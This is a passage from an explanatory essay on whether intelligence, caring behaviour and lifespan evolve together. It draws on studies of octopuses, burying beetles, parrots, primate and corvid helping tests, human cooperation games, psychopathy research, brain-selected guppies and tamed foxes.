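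Basava and colleagues do not interpret any of this as cause and effect. Rich habitats may favour larger brains, larger brains may allow animals to live in complicated habitats, or habitat may be correlated with some other trait that evolves together with the brain. Their sample covers about a tenth of living cephalopod species, and for most of these they had measurements from only one animal. Schooling is also a crude measure of social life, since a squid can school without forming lasting relationships. The results are good evidence that large brains do not require group living, but weaker evidence about care, which the study did not measure.

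### Octopus mothers

Cephalopods do show some care. Most octopus mothers guard their eggs, some for a very long time. In April 2007, researchers using a remotely operated vehicle saw a female octopus crawling towards a rock 1,397 metres down in a canyon off California. When they returned 38 days later, she was on the rock with her arms curled over a clutch of eggs. They recognised her by her scars on every visit until September 2011. By October she was gone, leaving the empty cases of about 160 eggs. In *Deep-Sea Octopus (Graneledone boreopacifica) Conducts the Longest-Known Egg-Brooding Period of Any Animal*, Robison, Seibel and Drazen (2014) put the brooding period at 53 months, more than twice as long as an elephant's pregnancy.

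Nobody saw her eat during the 53 months, but the visits covered only a small part of that time, so she may have eaten between them. She pushed away crabs and shrimps that came too close, and ignored pieces of crab that the researchers held out to her with the vehicle's arm. Her skin grew slack and her eyes clouded over. Cold water explains much of the long brooding period, because embryos develop slowly at 3 °C. Mothers in shallow water usually brood for one to three months. *First known observations of brooding, development, and hatching of fertilized eggs* (Khen, McCormick and colleagues, 2022) reports that the eggs of another deep-living octopus took up to ten months to develop at 8 to 10 °C.

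Hamilton's rule makes this devotion less surprising, because an octopus that breeds only once gives up almost no future offspring by exhausting herself to protect her eggs. Her behaviour also depends on a simple physical trigger. If a surgeon removes a brooding octopus's optic glands, she abandons her eggs and starts eating again. Nobody knows whether she wants her young to thrive, but she protects only her own eggs and stops when they hatch, so the young have no parent to learn from.

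### Devoted insects

Burying beetles are among the best-studied insect parents. A pair finds a dead mouse or small bird, buries it, strips off the fur or feathers, and raises its larvae on the meat. The larvae beg, and the parents feed them mouth to mouth. *Why do burying beetles bury?* explains that parents tending young have less energy for themselves and may be easier for predators to catch, which is probably why most animals provide no care and have more broods instead. Even so, care has evolved independently many times, often where young would otherwise starve or be eaten.

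*Parental effects alter the adaptive value of an adult behavioural trait* reports that every form of care measurably shortens these beetles' lifespan, which matters because a beetle that lives longer has more chances to find another carcass. But researchers disagree about how much care harms the parents. In *Why does it take two to tango?*, beetles that gave no care after their larvae hatched did not have more or heavier offspring over their lifetimes. One possible reason is that parents who stay can eat from the carcass too. *Access to resources buffers against effects of current reproduction* notes that parents that invest more in one brood do worse later in some animal species, but no worse or even better in others.

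Most ants and honeybees never breed, and a honeybee worker that stings a mammal to defend the nest usually dies. Living in such a society might even reduce the need for a large brain, since a worker that does only one job has less to learn. Basava and colleagues report that studies of social insects have produced inconsistent results, partly because in some species each worker moves through all the jobs as she ages.

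In mammals, too, helping can occur without larger brains. *Alternative Animal Models of Aging Research* (Holtze, Gorshkova and colleagues, 2021) describes African mole-rats that live in large families in which usually only the founding pair breeds and the others help. A study that Basava and colleagues cite found that solitary mole-rats had larger brains and more neurons than social ones, although differences in body size make the comparison difficult.

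Insects are cleverer than their brain size suggests. Bees may be able to tell human faces apart, for example, and some insects and spiders can plan or learn from others. Insects also may not care for their young in the sense used here, because a beetle could feed its larvae simply in response to their begging. Wanting another animal to do well probably requires the ability to represent how it is doing, which takes some intelligence. If so, intelligence could be necessary for care but not sufficient. Insects therefore show only that attentive behaviour does not need a large brain.

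### Long lives and large brains

Chimpanzees can live for 60 years, and common octopuses for about one. *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots* (Smeele, Conde and colleagues, 2022) sets out biologists' three main explanations of why large brains might go with long lives.

- Time to recoup the cost: a brain uses energy from the start, but the skills it makes possible come later. An animal that lives longer benefits from them for longer.
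- Better survival: a clever animal can cope with droughts, predators and new foods, so a large brain lengthens life.
- Slow growth: large brains take a long time to grow and leave parents with energy for fewer young. Species that develop slowly also tend to live long, even if cleverness does nothing to keep them alive.

Long life may also make intelligence useful in another way. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* cites the idea that a long-lived animal is more likely to face a severe crisis at some point, so it gains more from remembering where else to find food.

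Smeele and colleagues compared the explanations in parrots, using zoo records of 133,818 birds. Life expectancy ranged from less than 2 years in one small fig parrot to more than 35 in the scarlet macaw. Among parrots of the same body size, those with brains one standard deviation larger had life expectancies 0.22 standard deviations longer. If slow growth were the reason, this figure should have dropped to about zero once the researchers allowed for development time and clutch size. It dropped only to 0.18, which favours a direct effect of the brain. The result could also fit the first explanation, in which long life comes first, but then diet should have had a strong effect, and they found none.

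The zoo records complicate the survival explanation. Keepers feed parrots and protect them from hawks, so intelligence does little to help a parrot survive in a zoo. Larger-brained species must live longer there mainly because their bodies last longer. The disposable soma theory suggests that species with lower death rates in the wild may have evolved more durable bodies, which they keep in captivity.

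The pattern extends beyond parrots. *Large-brained mammals live longer* (2010) reports that, across 493 species, mammals with larger brains for their body size live longer and breed for longer. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* (Minias and Podlaszczuk, 2017) reports the same link with lifespan in 384 bird species. It also reconstructs the history of both traits and concludes that brain sizes diversified before lifespans did, as expected if larger brains led to longer lives. *A synergistic approach explains the evolutionary connection between brain size and longevity* (Silva, 2020) summarises a path analysis of birds that also supports a direct effect of brain size on lifespan.

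*Phylogenetically controlled life history trait meta-analysis in cetaceans* (2023) reports that whales and dolphins are an exception, with larger-brained species living shorter lives. The researchers expected the opposite. They suggest that whales and dolphins may have evolved under different pressures from most mammals, and may resemble some social carnivores that share the care of their young. Animals can also live long without large brains. Holtze and colleagues list the red sea urchin, which can live for 200 years, and the ocean quahog, a clam with a record lifespan of 507 years.

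### How a short life can favour fast learning

*Need for speed* (Liedtke and Fromhage, 2019) shows why an animal that lives only a year can still benefit from a good brain, even though it has little time to recoup the resources its brain uses. A long life gives an animal more time to benefit from what it learns, but it also allows the animal to learn slowly.

Suppose an animal can eat easy food worth 2 units a day, or learn to open shells worth 10 units a day. A slow learner needs 30 days to master shells and a fast one needs 10, and neither gets any food from shells while learning. The fast learner's larger brain uses energy that would otherwise go into offspring, which reduces the value of everything it gathers by a fifth. The table gives the total value each would gain over its life.

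| Length of life | Never learns | Learns slowly | Learns fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 24 | 0 | 16 |
| 40 days | 80 | 100 | 240 |
| 400 days | 800 | 3,700 | 3,120 |

An animal with 12 days to live should stick to easy food. With 40 days, it does best to learn fast. With 400 days, the extra 20 days that a slow learner needs hardly matter, and slow learning is better because it takes a brain that uses less energy. The two kinds of learning are equal at 110 days, when both yield 800, and slow learning is better for any longer life.

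Liedtke and Fromhage simulated populations of 200 foragers for 200 generations, with three kinds of food. The first needed no learning, the second a little and the third a lot. Investment in learning rose sharply once life was just long enough to master the second food, then declined as lives grew longer. It rose and declined again around the lifespan at which the third food became learnable. At some lifespans, populations split into two types, one that learned fast and another that specialised in the easy food.

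A longer life can still favour more learning if it brings new problems to solve. The model also leaves out contests in which each side has to keep up with the other, such as those between predators and prey. Liedtke and Fromhage expect heavy investment in intelligence in these contests, even in long-lived animals. Octopuses have soft bodies and many fish eat them, so a contest with predators may explain their brains better than their short lives do.

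Short life can also affect how animals learn. Deffner and McElreath (2020), in *The importance of life history and population regulation*, simulated animals that could either work things out for themselves, at some risk of dying young, or copy a randomly chosen adult. Shorter lives favoured copying. Longer-lived animals had more time to make up for the early risk, and the world was more likely to have changed since the adults around them had learned. Cutting the risk from 5% to 1% largely removed the effect of lifespan. Octopuses don't fit the model's pattern, because they live short lives but mostly learn alone. However, the model assumes every young animal has adults to copy, while a young octopus has no parent and risks being eaten by its neighbours.

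### Four combinations

One species of each kind is enough to show that intelligence, caring behaviour and lifespan can vary almost independently. The table counts caring behaviour as care, whatever the motive.

| | Much care for others | Little or no care for others |
|---|---|---|
| **More intelligent** | Chimpanzee (up to 60 years) | Common cuttlefish (1 to 2 years) |
| **Less intelligent** | Burying beetle (a few months) | Ocean quahog (up to 507 years) |

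Cuttlefish show that intelligence does not require a long life, group living or extended parenting. They are unusually independent evidence because cephalopods and vertebrates last shared an ancestor more than 500 million years ago and evolved large brains separately. Parental provisioning may well have been necessary for large brains in birds and mammals, but large brains can evolve in at least one other way.

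Cephalopods are also evidence against the simplest version of the idea that intelligence produces care, which holds that any intelligent animal will become caring. They are much weaker evidence against the idea that care appears only at some higher level of intelligence, perhaps the human level. They are also consistent with Darwin's theory, because an octopus that eats its neighbour has no social instincts for its intellect to develop.

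All four animals in the table come from lineages subject to reproduction, kinship, metabolism and death, so they cannot show what intelligence would be like without these conditions. The octopus's cleverness and lack of family life therefore don't make it a preview of an intelligent machine. Cannibalism feeds an animal that has to eat, and dying after one brood is a way of dividing limited energy between a body and its offspring. The octopus's indifference to other octopuses evolved, as did the chimpanzee's concern for the loser of a fight.

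## Behavioural experiments: whether cleverer animals and people help more

Helping is hard to compare across species when the situations differ, as when a chimpanzee grooms the loser of a fight and a beetle feeds its larvae. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving many species the same opportunity to help and counting how often each takes it.

### The group service test

Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, tested 24 groups from 15 primate species: two lemurs, nine monkeys and four apes, including humans (kindergarten children). In their "group service" test, food sits on a sliding board just outside the cage. An animal can pull a handle to bring the board up to the mesh, but the food is too far along the board for it to reach, and the board slides away when the animal lets go. It can only hold the board in place while another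 member of the group takes the food.

The researchers wanted to measure help that wasn't prompted by begging or distress. Each animal first learned to work the board with food next to the handle, where it could feed itself. The researchers then ran five test sessions, each with 70 opportunities to feed others, alternating with five control sessions in which the experimenter went through similar motions without putting any food in the bowl. An animal that pulled just as much when the bowl was empty was probably playing or exploring, so its deliveries were left out of the score. The researchers also scored only the last two test sessions, because by then an animal that pulled in the hope of eating had had plenty of time to learn that it wouldn't get the food.

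Groups that kept delivering food were tested again with a fine grid blocking access to it. Animals that pulled because they could not resist visible food should have kept pulling, while those that pulled to feed others should have gradually stopped.

Burkart and colleagues compared eight possible predictors of helping, using phylogenetic regression and AICc, a measure of fit on which lower is better. The table gives the gap in AICc between each predictor and the best one. A gap of Δ means that the best predictor has e^(Δ/2) times as much support from the data, so even the smallest gap, 16, means about 3,000 times as much.

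| Predictor | Gap without humans | Gap with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Care of infants by anyone but the mother | 0 | 0 |
| Bonds between mates | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Social tolerance (how evenly the group shares access to food) | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Brain size | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Bonds between females | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| Hunting together | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| Bonds between males | 23.8 | 29.4 |
| Groups that split up and rejoin (a sign of self-control) | 23.8 | 29.4 |

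The study included brain size because unprompted help might require an animal to work out what others want. But non-human species with larger brains helped slightly less. This weak trend disappeared once the analysis allowed for allomaternal care, so it is not good evidence that intelligence makes primates selfish. The children helped a great deal, but about as much as expected for a monkey species with as much allomaternal care as humans have.

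A chimpanzee's brain is about fifty times as heavy as a marmoset's, yet the 29 chimpanzees, who lived in one large group, helped far less than the 30 marmosets, who lived in five small groups. Chimpanzee mothers raise their infants largely alone, while marmoset fathers and older siblings carry and feed the young. *Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality* (Brucks, Dam and colleagues, 2025) lists figures from an earlier run of the same test, in which marmosets delivered food in 60.9% of trials and capuchins, which have much larger brains, in 3.1%.

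The group service test may underrate chimpanzees, because they seem better at responding to a need than at anticipating one. *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007) found that chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human about as much as human infants did, whether or not they got a reward. In another experiment, chimpanzees used a newly learned skill to help an unrelated chimpanzee get to food. A low score in the group service test counts against the idea that greater intelligence alone makes an animal look for chances to help, but it doesn't show that the animal never cares about others.

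### Objections to the primate result

Three of the 15 species were marmosets or tamarins, which belong to one family and probably inherited shared infant care from a common ancestor. *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)* points out that they were the only cooperative breeders in the sample apart from humans. The evolutionary sample size for cooperative breeding is therefore two. According to the same study, a major criticism of the cooperative breeding hypothesis, the idea that shared care of the young makes a species more helpful, is that the evidence came only from primates. If the hypothesis is true, the same pattern should appear in other lineages.

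Burkart and colleagues found little sign that related species resembled each other beyond what the predictors explained. But a single large change on one branch, such as the one that led to marmosets and tamarins, can still mislead phylogenetic regression. A better defence of their result is that they scored infant care by degree and included care by fathers, so the comparison did not rest entirely on cooperative breeders.

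Burkart and colleagues also tested only one group in 11 of the 15 species. *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014_The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2021) reanalyses the data with simulations to examine whether testing several groups of every species would have led to the same conclusion. Suppose that groups of the same species typically score 20 percentage points above or below the species average. A single group would then miss the average by about 20 points, and the mean of five groups by about 20 ÷ √5, or 9. Random errors of this kind more often hide a pattern than create one. But the sample included only four cooperative breeders, and each of the two tamarin species had only one group, so one or two unusually generous groups could strongly affect the result.

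The original analysis partly addressed this problem. Burkart and colleagues also analysed the 24 groups separately, accounting for species, and allomaternal care still predicted helping. This is reassuring about the marmosets, but it can't show how a second group of tamarins would have behaved.

Chimpanzee groups can differ in how much their members help one another. In *Chimpanzees behave prosocially in a group-specific manner*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2021) gave three groups at a Zambian sanctuary a button that released fruit juice from a fountain about five metres away. The juice flowed only while a chimpanzee held the button down, so the one pressing could not drink. Over about 27 two-hour sessions in each group, the 29 chimpanzees who regularly used the button pressed it more and more while others were drinking. They pressed it less when the juice came from a fountain that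 none of them could reach.

After about a third of the 3,636 presses, the chimpanzee that had pressed went to the fountain, perhaps hoping for a drink. Pressing for others still increased when the researchers left these cases out. One group gave juice significantly more often than the other two, and a fourth group never took part. Relatives received a larger share of the help in the less tolerant of the two groups where the researchers could test for this. Testing only one of these groups could have given a quite different idea of how helpful chimpanzees are. Van Leeuwen and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees may help on purpose, but they leave the motive open.

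Bonobos did worse, despite their reputation for being gentler than chimpanzees. Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022), in *Adult bonobos show no prosociality*, gave the group service test to 13 bonobos and saw only a little helping, all of it by immature bonobos. The adults were keen to get food for themselves. This study also tested a single group, and van Leeuwen, Staes and colleagues (2023), in *Group-specific expressions of co-feeding tolerance in bonobos and chimpanzees*, found that an ape's group predicts how well it tolerates others at food better than its species does.

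Thornton and colleagues criticised the cooperative breeding hypothesis on other grounds in 2016. The group service test mainly measures whether adults feed other adults, which marmosets and tamarins hardly ever do in the wild. They give food almost entirely to the young, usually by letting a begging youngster take it, and they often resist. Most reported transfers between wild adults are thefts by the dominant female. Thornton and colleagues also see no reason why helpers would need a special motive. Hormones and signals from infants already lead fathers in many species to look after their young, and the same mechanisms could work in helpers.

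Burkart and van Schaik had conceded that shared infant care poses no special intellectual challenge. They maintained that it requires tolerance and a readiness to help unprompted, and that these motives can improve performance in social tasks as a side effect. This fits the observations from the wild if a motive that evolved for feeding infants also affects how adults treat each other when an experimenter makes it easy for them to feed one another. Helping in the test would then be care for the young extended to adults, much as human attachment can extend to unrelated children raised in the same house. In that case, the test would be weak evidence of how marmosets behave in everyday life, but still some evidence of where their motives come from.

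Results from other tests are mixed. Meerkats breed cooperatively but did not help in a separate experiment, and cotton-top tamarins helped in the group service test but not in a different test. Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues (2020) mention both results in *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* when they explain why every species should be tested with the same procedure.

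### Crows and parrots

Birds offer an independent test, since shared care of the young evolved separately in them. Horn and colleagues rebuilt the apparatus as a seesaw and tested 72 corvids of eight species. When a bird lands on one perch, food rolls within reach of another perch, and the food rolls away again if the first bird leaves. Brucks and colleagues later used the same design with four species of parrot. The figures below are the percentage of food items that birds delivered in the last two test sessions. The corvid figures include only deliveries by birds that passed the controls, while the parrot figures include all deliveries.

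| Species | Breeds cooperatively? | Food delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Azure-winged magpie | Yes | 98% and 64% (two groups) |
| Carrion crow | Sometimes | 57% |
| Jackdaw | No | 33% |
| Common raven | No | 21% |
| Large-billed crow | No | 16% |
| Rook | No | 2% |
| New Caledonian crow | Probably not | 70% and 0% (two groups) |
| Siberian jay | No | 0% and 0% (two groups) |
| Eclectus parrot | Yes | 98% |
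| Blue-headed macaw | No | 94% |
| Galah (a cockatoo) | No | 78% |
| African grey parrot | No | 25% |

Ravens and African greys are among the best problem-solving birds, but both scored low. The azure-winged magpie has a much smaller brain than a raven but delivered at least three times as much food. Ravens can work with a partner when both gain, but they have done little for others in other experiments too. *Subadult ravens generally don't transfer valuable tokens to conspecifics* reports that young ravens rarely passed a companion tokens worth food when they gained nothing themselves.

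New Caledonian crows, which make tools in the wild, were at both extremes. A group of three delivered 70% of the food, with one juvenile delivering nearly all of it, while a group of two delivered none. Horn and colleagues say there is no reason to think the less helpful corvids are less intelligent than the others.

Shared care of the young explains the results better, but not as well as it did in primates. Corvids from cooperatively breeding species landed on the giving perch more often, though this difference was mainly among females. Among males, nesting in colonies mattered more, perhaps because colonial birds must tolerate close neighbours. The findings are fragile because there were only two cooperatively breeding species, and the overall model was no longer reliable when the researchers removed the jackdaws. The low scores may also have practical explanations, since only three of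 the 12 rooks got used to the apparatus and the Siberian jays were the only birds tested in the wild.

The eclectus, the only cooperatively breeding parrot of the four species, had the highest score, though blue-headed macaws, which have no helpers at the nest, scored nearly as high. Eclectus parrots also landed on the giving perch before another bird was waiting to be fed, whereas 90% of deliveries by African greys and macaws came when another bird was already in place. The estimated effect of cooperative breeding was not statistically significant, and with only one group of each species, it could not be separated from the effects of tolerance and nesting habits.

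A species' score can also change quickly. African greys delivered 85% of the food in their first session and 25% in the last two, then 82.5% when the researchers repeated the test some weeks later. The score may have dropped because a few intolerant birds kept others away from the apparatus. In earlier experiments with tokens, African greys helped each other and blue-headed macaws did not, the reverse of the result in this test.

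Two eclectus parrots and two galahs found a way to get their own next reward sooner. Every sixth trial put food within reach of the bird on the giving perch, and in the control sessions, stepping onto that perch ended the trial early. These four birds stepped onto it repeatedly. Without the two eclectus, the species' deliveries over all test sessions drop from 99% to 49%. Noticing the loophole took some intelligence, but the food these birds gave to others may have been a by-product of getting food for themselves.

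### Cooperation among people

In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) measured participants' intelligence on one day and had them play a game for money on a second day. They used the test scores to group participants, so that everyone played with people of similar ability.

The main game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players separately chose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, they got 48 points each, and if both defected, they got 25 each. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. After each round, it was random whether the same two people played again, and they could not talk to each other.

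*Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2014) reports that higher- and lower-intelligence groups began by cooperating at similar rates. Cooperation then rose to almost 100% in the higher-intelligence groups and declined in the others. When the chance of another round was lower, their cooperation rates did not differ.

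A calculation with the same payoffs shows why the expected length of the game matters. Suppose each player either always defects or plays tit-for-tat, copying the partner. A pair can expect to play four rounds if the chance of another round is three quarters, and two rounds if it is one half. The table gives a player's expected total payoff.

| Expected rounds | Your strategy | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
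|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Tit-for-tat | 192 | 87 |
| 4 | Always defect | 125 | 100 |
| 2 | Tit-for-tat | 96 | 37 |
| 2 | Always defect | 75 | 50 |

With four rounds ahead, tit-for-tat gains 67 points if the partner reciprocates and loses 13 if not, so it is the better choice if the partner is at least 16% likely to reciprocate (13 ÷ 80). With two rounds ahead, it gains only 21 and loses 13, so the partner has to be at least 38% likely to reciprocate (13 ÷ 34). This is the reciprocity condition again, adjusted for uncertainty about what the partner will do.

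If intelligent people cooperated because they cared more about their partners, they should have cooperated more than others even when few future rounds were likely. A player who cooperates with a cooperating partner loses 2 points in that round and gives the partner 36 more. Someone who valued a partner's points just one eighteenth as much as their own would therefore break even without any future rounds. The more intelligent players did not cooperate more when few future rounds were likely, which suggests they were better at seeing when cooperation would earn them more points.

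Proto and colleagues suggest, more specifically, that less intelligent players make more mistakes in carrying out a strategy. They compare this to "goal neglect", in which people fail to apply a rule even though they can state it. In the standard demonstration, participants read out letters on one side of a screen until a minus sign appears, which means they should switch to the other side. Those with lower intelligence scores more often keep reading from the same side. Similarly, a player might know that continued cooperation earns more overall but still take 2 extra points now, then lose 23 in each later round because the partner stops cooperating.

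If this explanation is right, intelligence should matter less in games where departing from the agreed pattern brings no immediate gain. In the stag hunt, for example, a player who abandons joint cooperation immediately gets 25 points instead of 48. Proto and colleagues did find that intelligence had its strong effect in games where present gain conflicted with later loss. They also sorted people by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust and is much closer to care than intelligence is. More agreeable groups cooperated more at first, but the difference did not last.

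Two later experiments also fit the strategic explanation. In *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) put people of different intelligence in the same groups. Overall cooperation was higher than in groups separated by intelligence, and the less intelligent players earned more, but the more intelligent ones earned less. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how their partner had scored on an intelligence test. This reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players were less willing to trust a less intelligent partner. In a game where the players had to agree on which of them would get the better outcome, more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred. Someone who cooperated out of concern for their partner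 would have little reason to stop after learning the partner's score.

Some of the evidence is harder to explain by self-interest. Proto and colleagues describe a study by Stephen Burks and others of a trust game played only once, in which one person sends money and the other decides how much to send back. More intelligent people sent more as first players, which they could have done because they expected a good return. But as second players, they also sent back more to people who had been generous and less to people who had not. A purely selfish second player would send back nothing, since the game is over. Intelligence may therefore go with a stronger sense of fairness as well as better strategy, though fairness that includes punishing ungenerous people is not quite the same as care.

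### Psychopathy and intelligence

If intelligence produced care, people who lack concern for others would tend to be less intelligent. Fictional villains like Hannibal Lecter suggest the opposite. Hervey Cleckley, the psychiatrist whose 1941 book shaped the modern idea of psychopathy, also listed "good intelligence" among the psychopath's characteristics.

*Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) combined the available studies and found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and overall psychopathy, so more intelligent people were very slightly less psychopathic. If both traits follow a bell curve, this correlation means that about 48% of people with above-average intelligence are more psychopathic than average, compared with 52% of those with below-average intelligence. An earlier meta-analysis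 had found no link, but it left out children, prisoners and psychiatric patients, groups that psychopathy researchers often study.

The overall psychopathy score combines traits that have little to do with each other, including superficial charm, manipulativeness, callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of long-term plans. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found that the interpersonal traits, such as charm and manipulation, were more common in intelligent people, while the emotional ones, such as a lack of empathy and remorse, were less common. The emotional traits are the closest to an absence of care, so this is some evidence that intelligence and concern for others go together in people.

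It is weak evidence, though. A difficult childhood might harm both test scores and the capacity for attachment, and a clever person may be better at hiding callousness from an interviewer. The studies' results also varied considerably. In the same meta-analysis, intelligence correlated at −0.13 with antisocial personality disorder and −0.11 with conduct disorder, which clinicians diagnose mainly from behaviour such as aggression and rule-breaking. Intelligent people may avoid such behaviour partly because they foresee the consequences. Intelligence had a small positive correlation, 0.06, with oppositional defiant disorder, a pattern of anger and defiance in children.

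Callous people with high IQs had parents, get hungry and will die, like every marmoset, magpie and student in these experiments. The experimental subjects differ in who looks after the young, how tolerant their companions are, or how long a game is likely to last. In the earlier equation for care, a correlation near zero among people would suggest that b + d is near zero, at least over the range of human intelligence, but would leave b unknown.

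## Experiments that change brain size, care or kinship separately

The small correlation between intelligence and concern for others in people may come from a shared cause, such as a difficult childhood. Experimenters can avoid this problem by changing one trait and checking whether the other changes too. Biologists have bred fish for larger brains and foxes for tameness, and have switched parental behaviour on and off in mice and octopuses. In computer simulations, they can also remove kinship altogether.

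### Guppies with larger and smaller brains

Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and colleagues in Sweden have bred some guppies for larger brains and others for smaller ones. They could weigh a brain only after killing the fish, so they let each pair produce at least two broods first. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes the selection, which started with 75 pairs in each of three separate populations. Longer fish have heavier brains, so the researchers scored each fish by how much its brain weight differed from the weight expected for its length, then added the two parents' scores. In each population, young from the top quarter of pairs founded a large-brained line and young from the bottom quarter founded a small-brained line. After that, the researchers bred from the 30 most extreme pairs in each generation.

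By the fifth generation, the lines differed by 15.4% in brain size relative to body size and by 11.9% in number of neurons, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*. In a single population, an unrelated gene could become common in the large-brained line by chance. Using three populations reduces this risk because the same gene is unlikely to become common by chance in all three large-brained lines.

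Breeding also avoids a problem with comparisons across species. Brain size and body size are so closely correlated that adjusting for body size can reverse the apparent effect of brain size. With all the variables standardised, the adjusted effect of brain size on some other trait is

(brain–trait correlation − brain–body correlation × body–trait correlation) ÷ (1 − brain–body correlation²)

When brain size and body size are strongly correlated, a small change in the correlation between body size and a trait can reverse the estimated effect of brain size on that trait. Suppose brain size has a correlation of 0.94 with body size and 0.40 with the trait. If the correlation between body size and the trait is 0.38, the effect of brain size after adjusting for body size is 0.37. If it is 0.45, the effect is −0.20. In *Controlling for body size leads to inferential biases in the biological sciences*,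 Rogell, Dowling and Husby (2019) reanalysed 129 estimates from 34 studies of brain evolution. In 81% of them, brain size and body size had opposite effects when both were in the same regression, which is often hard to interpret biologically. Adult guppies in the large- and small-brained lines have the same body size, so researchers can compare the lines without adjusting for it.

After two generations of selection, the researchers gave females a learning test, and the large-brained ones did better. *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) describes and defends the test. During training, a card with four small symbols stood at one side of the tank and a card with two large symbols at the other, with food beside only one of them. The two sets of symbols covered the same total area. In the final test there was no food and all the symbols were the same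 size, so a fish could not succeed by having learned to prefer large or small symbols.

The biologists Sue Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that this showed better learning. For example, small-brained fish might have eaten less during training and had fewer chances to learn, or large-brained fish might have noticed the symbols more easily. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that all the fish ate every day, because the trials were their only source of food. Untrained fish from the same lines showed no clear preference for either number. They also argued that selection had not enlarged the visual part of the brain more than other parts. This last reply is less convincing, since a brain that is larger all over has a larger visual part too.

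In other tests, larger brains seem to have made the guppies somewhat better at learning, but not in every task. *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) found that large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. But brain size did not predict which strategies females used when the rewarded choice kept switching.

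Large-brained guppies also developed smaller guts and had fewer offspring, as the expensive brain hypothesis predicts. In *Large brains, short life*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019) kept 60 guppies in individual tanks, with nearly unlimited food and no predators, until they died. Small-brained fish lived 22% longer on average than large-brained fish (1,274 days versus 1,044).

Parrots show the opposite pattern, and their larger-brained species may have had time to evolve more durable bodies. The guppies were selected for only four generations, all in safe tanks, so they had the drawbacks of a larger brain without time to evolve a more durable body. A larger brain can be an advantage where there are predators. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports that large-brained females survived 13.5% longer than small-brained ones in streams with predators,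 but brain size made no difference to male survival.

### Whether larger brains made guppies more sociable

Guppies swim in shoals, recognise one another and prefer companions that share the risk of approaching a predator to inspect it. If a larger brain helped with this kind of social life, the large-brained lines might be more sociable. De Meester (2025), in *Individual recognition in guppies does not require large brains*, gave 48 guppies a choice between a stranger and a fish they had lived with for over a year. They generally spent more time near the familiar fish, and brain size made no difference. In a second experiment, 60 guppies were fed beside the same unfamiliar fish 21 times. Neither line came to prefer that fish, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of brain size. De Meester also cites an earlier finding that the lines do not differ in shoaling.

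Another set of guppy lines differs by about 10% in the size of the telencephalon, a part of the forebrain involved in learning and memory. In *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals*, Boussard, Ahlkvist and colleagues (2025) released 121 shoals of eight fish into a Y-shaped maze with a model predator in one arm. Most of the shoal reached the safe arm in an average of 50 seconds in the large-telencephalon lines and 75 seconds in the others. But the two kinds of shoal kept equally close together and were equally well aligned, and *Relative telencephalon size does not affect collective motion in the guppy* found no difference between the lines in how groups moved in an open arena. Conversely, Boussard and colleagues note that when researchers bred guppies for their tendency to school, the telencephalon did not change in size.

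Predator inspection is probably the closest these fish come to taking a risk for one another, since fish that stay behind can learn from those that approach the predator. Van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies*, found that large-brained females spent less time inspecting predators. They may have been leaving the risk to others, or they may have needed less time to judge the danger.

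None of these behaviours is care in the sense used here, and guppies are a poor species for studying care because a guppy mother gives birth to live young and then ignores or eats them. The experiments show that selection can improve learning without making a fish more sociable, but they do not show how a larger brain would affect a parent that cares for its young. When the first results came out, the anthropologist Leslie Aiello told National Geographic, in *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, that she was wary of extending them beyond guppies and would like to see similar work on mammals such as mice.

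### Siberian foxes

The best-known experiment of the opposite kind selected for temperament without selecting for intelligence. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding farmed silver foxes for tameness in Siberia, and Lyudmila Trut continued the work after his death. Experimenters offered each cub food by hand while trying to stroke it. They bred from only about a fifth of the females and a twentieth of the males, and deliberately did not train the foxes. By the sixth generation, some cubs were whimpering for attention and licking the experimenters' hands. A separate line bred for aggression became fiercer.

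Tameness did affect performance on one kind of problem. In 2005 Brian Hare and colleagues reported that cubs from the tame line were better than ordinary farm foxes at following a person's pointing to hidden food, and about as good as dog puppies. Nobody had selected the foxes for this ability. Hare and colleagues suggest it came with the loss of fear and aggression, since a fox that is not afraid of people can pay attention to what they do. If so, changing an animal's feelings towards others can change what it can learn from them, and a correlation between friendliness and social skill need not mean that the skill caused the friendliness.

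Erin Hecht and colleagues scanned the brains of 30 male foxes in 2021 and found more grey matter in the tame line than in ordinary farm foxes. The aggressive line also had more, in many of the same regions, so whatever enlarged these brains was compatible with both tameness and aggression.

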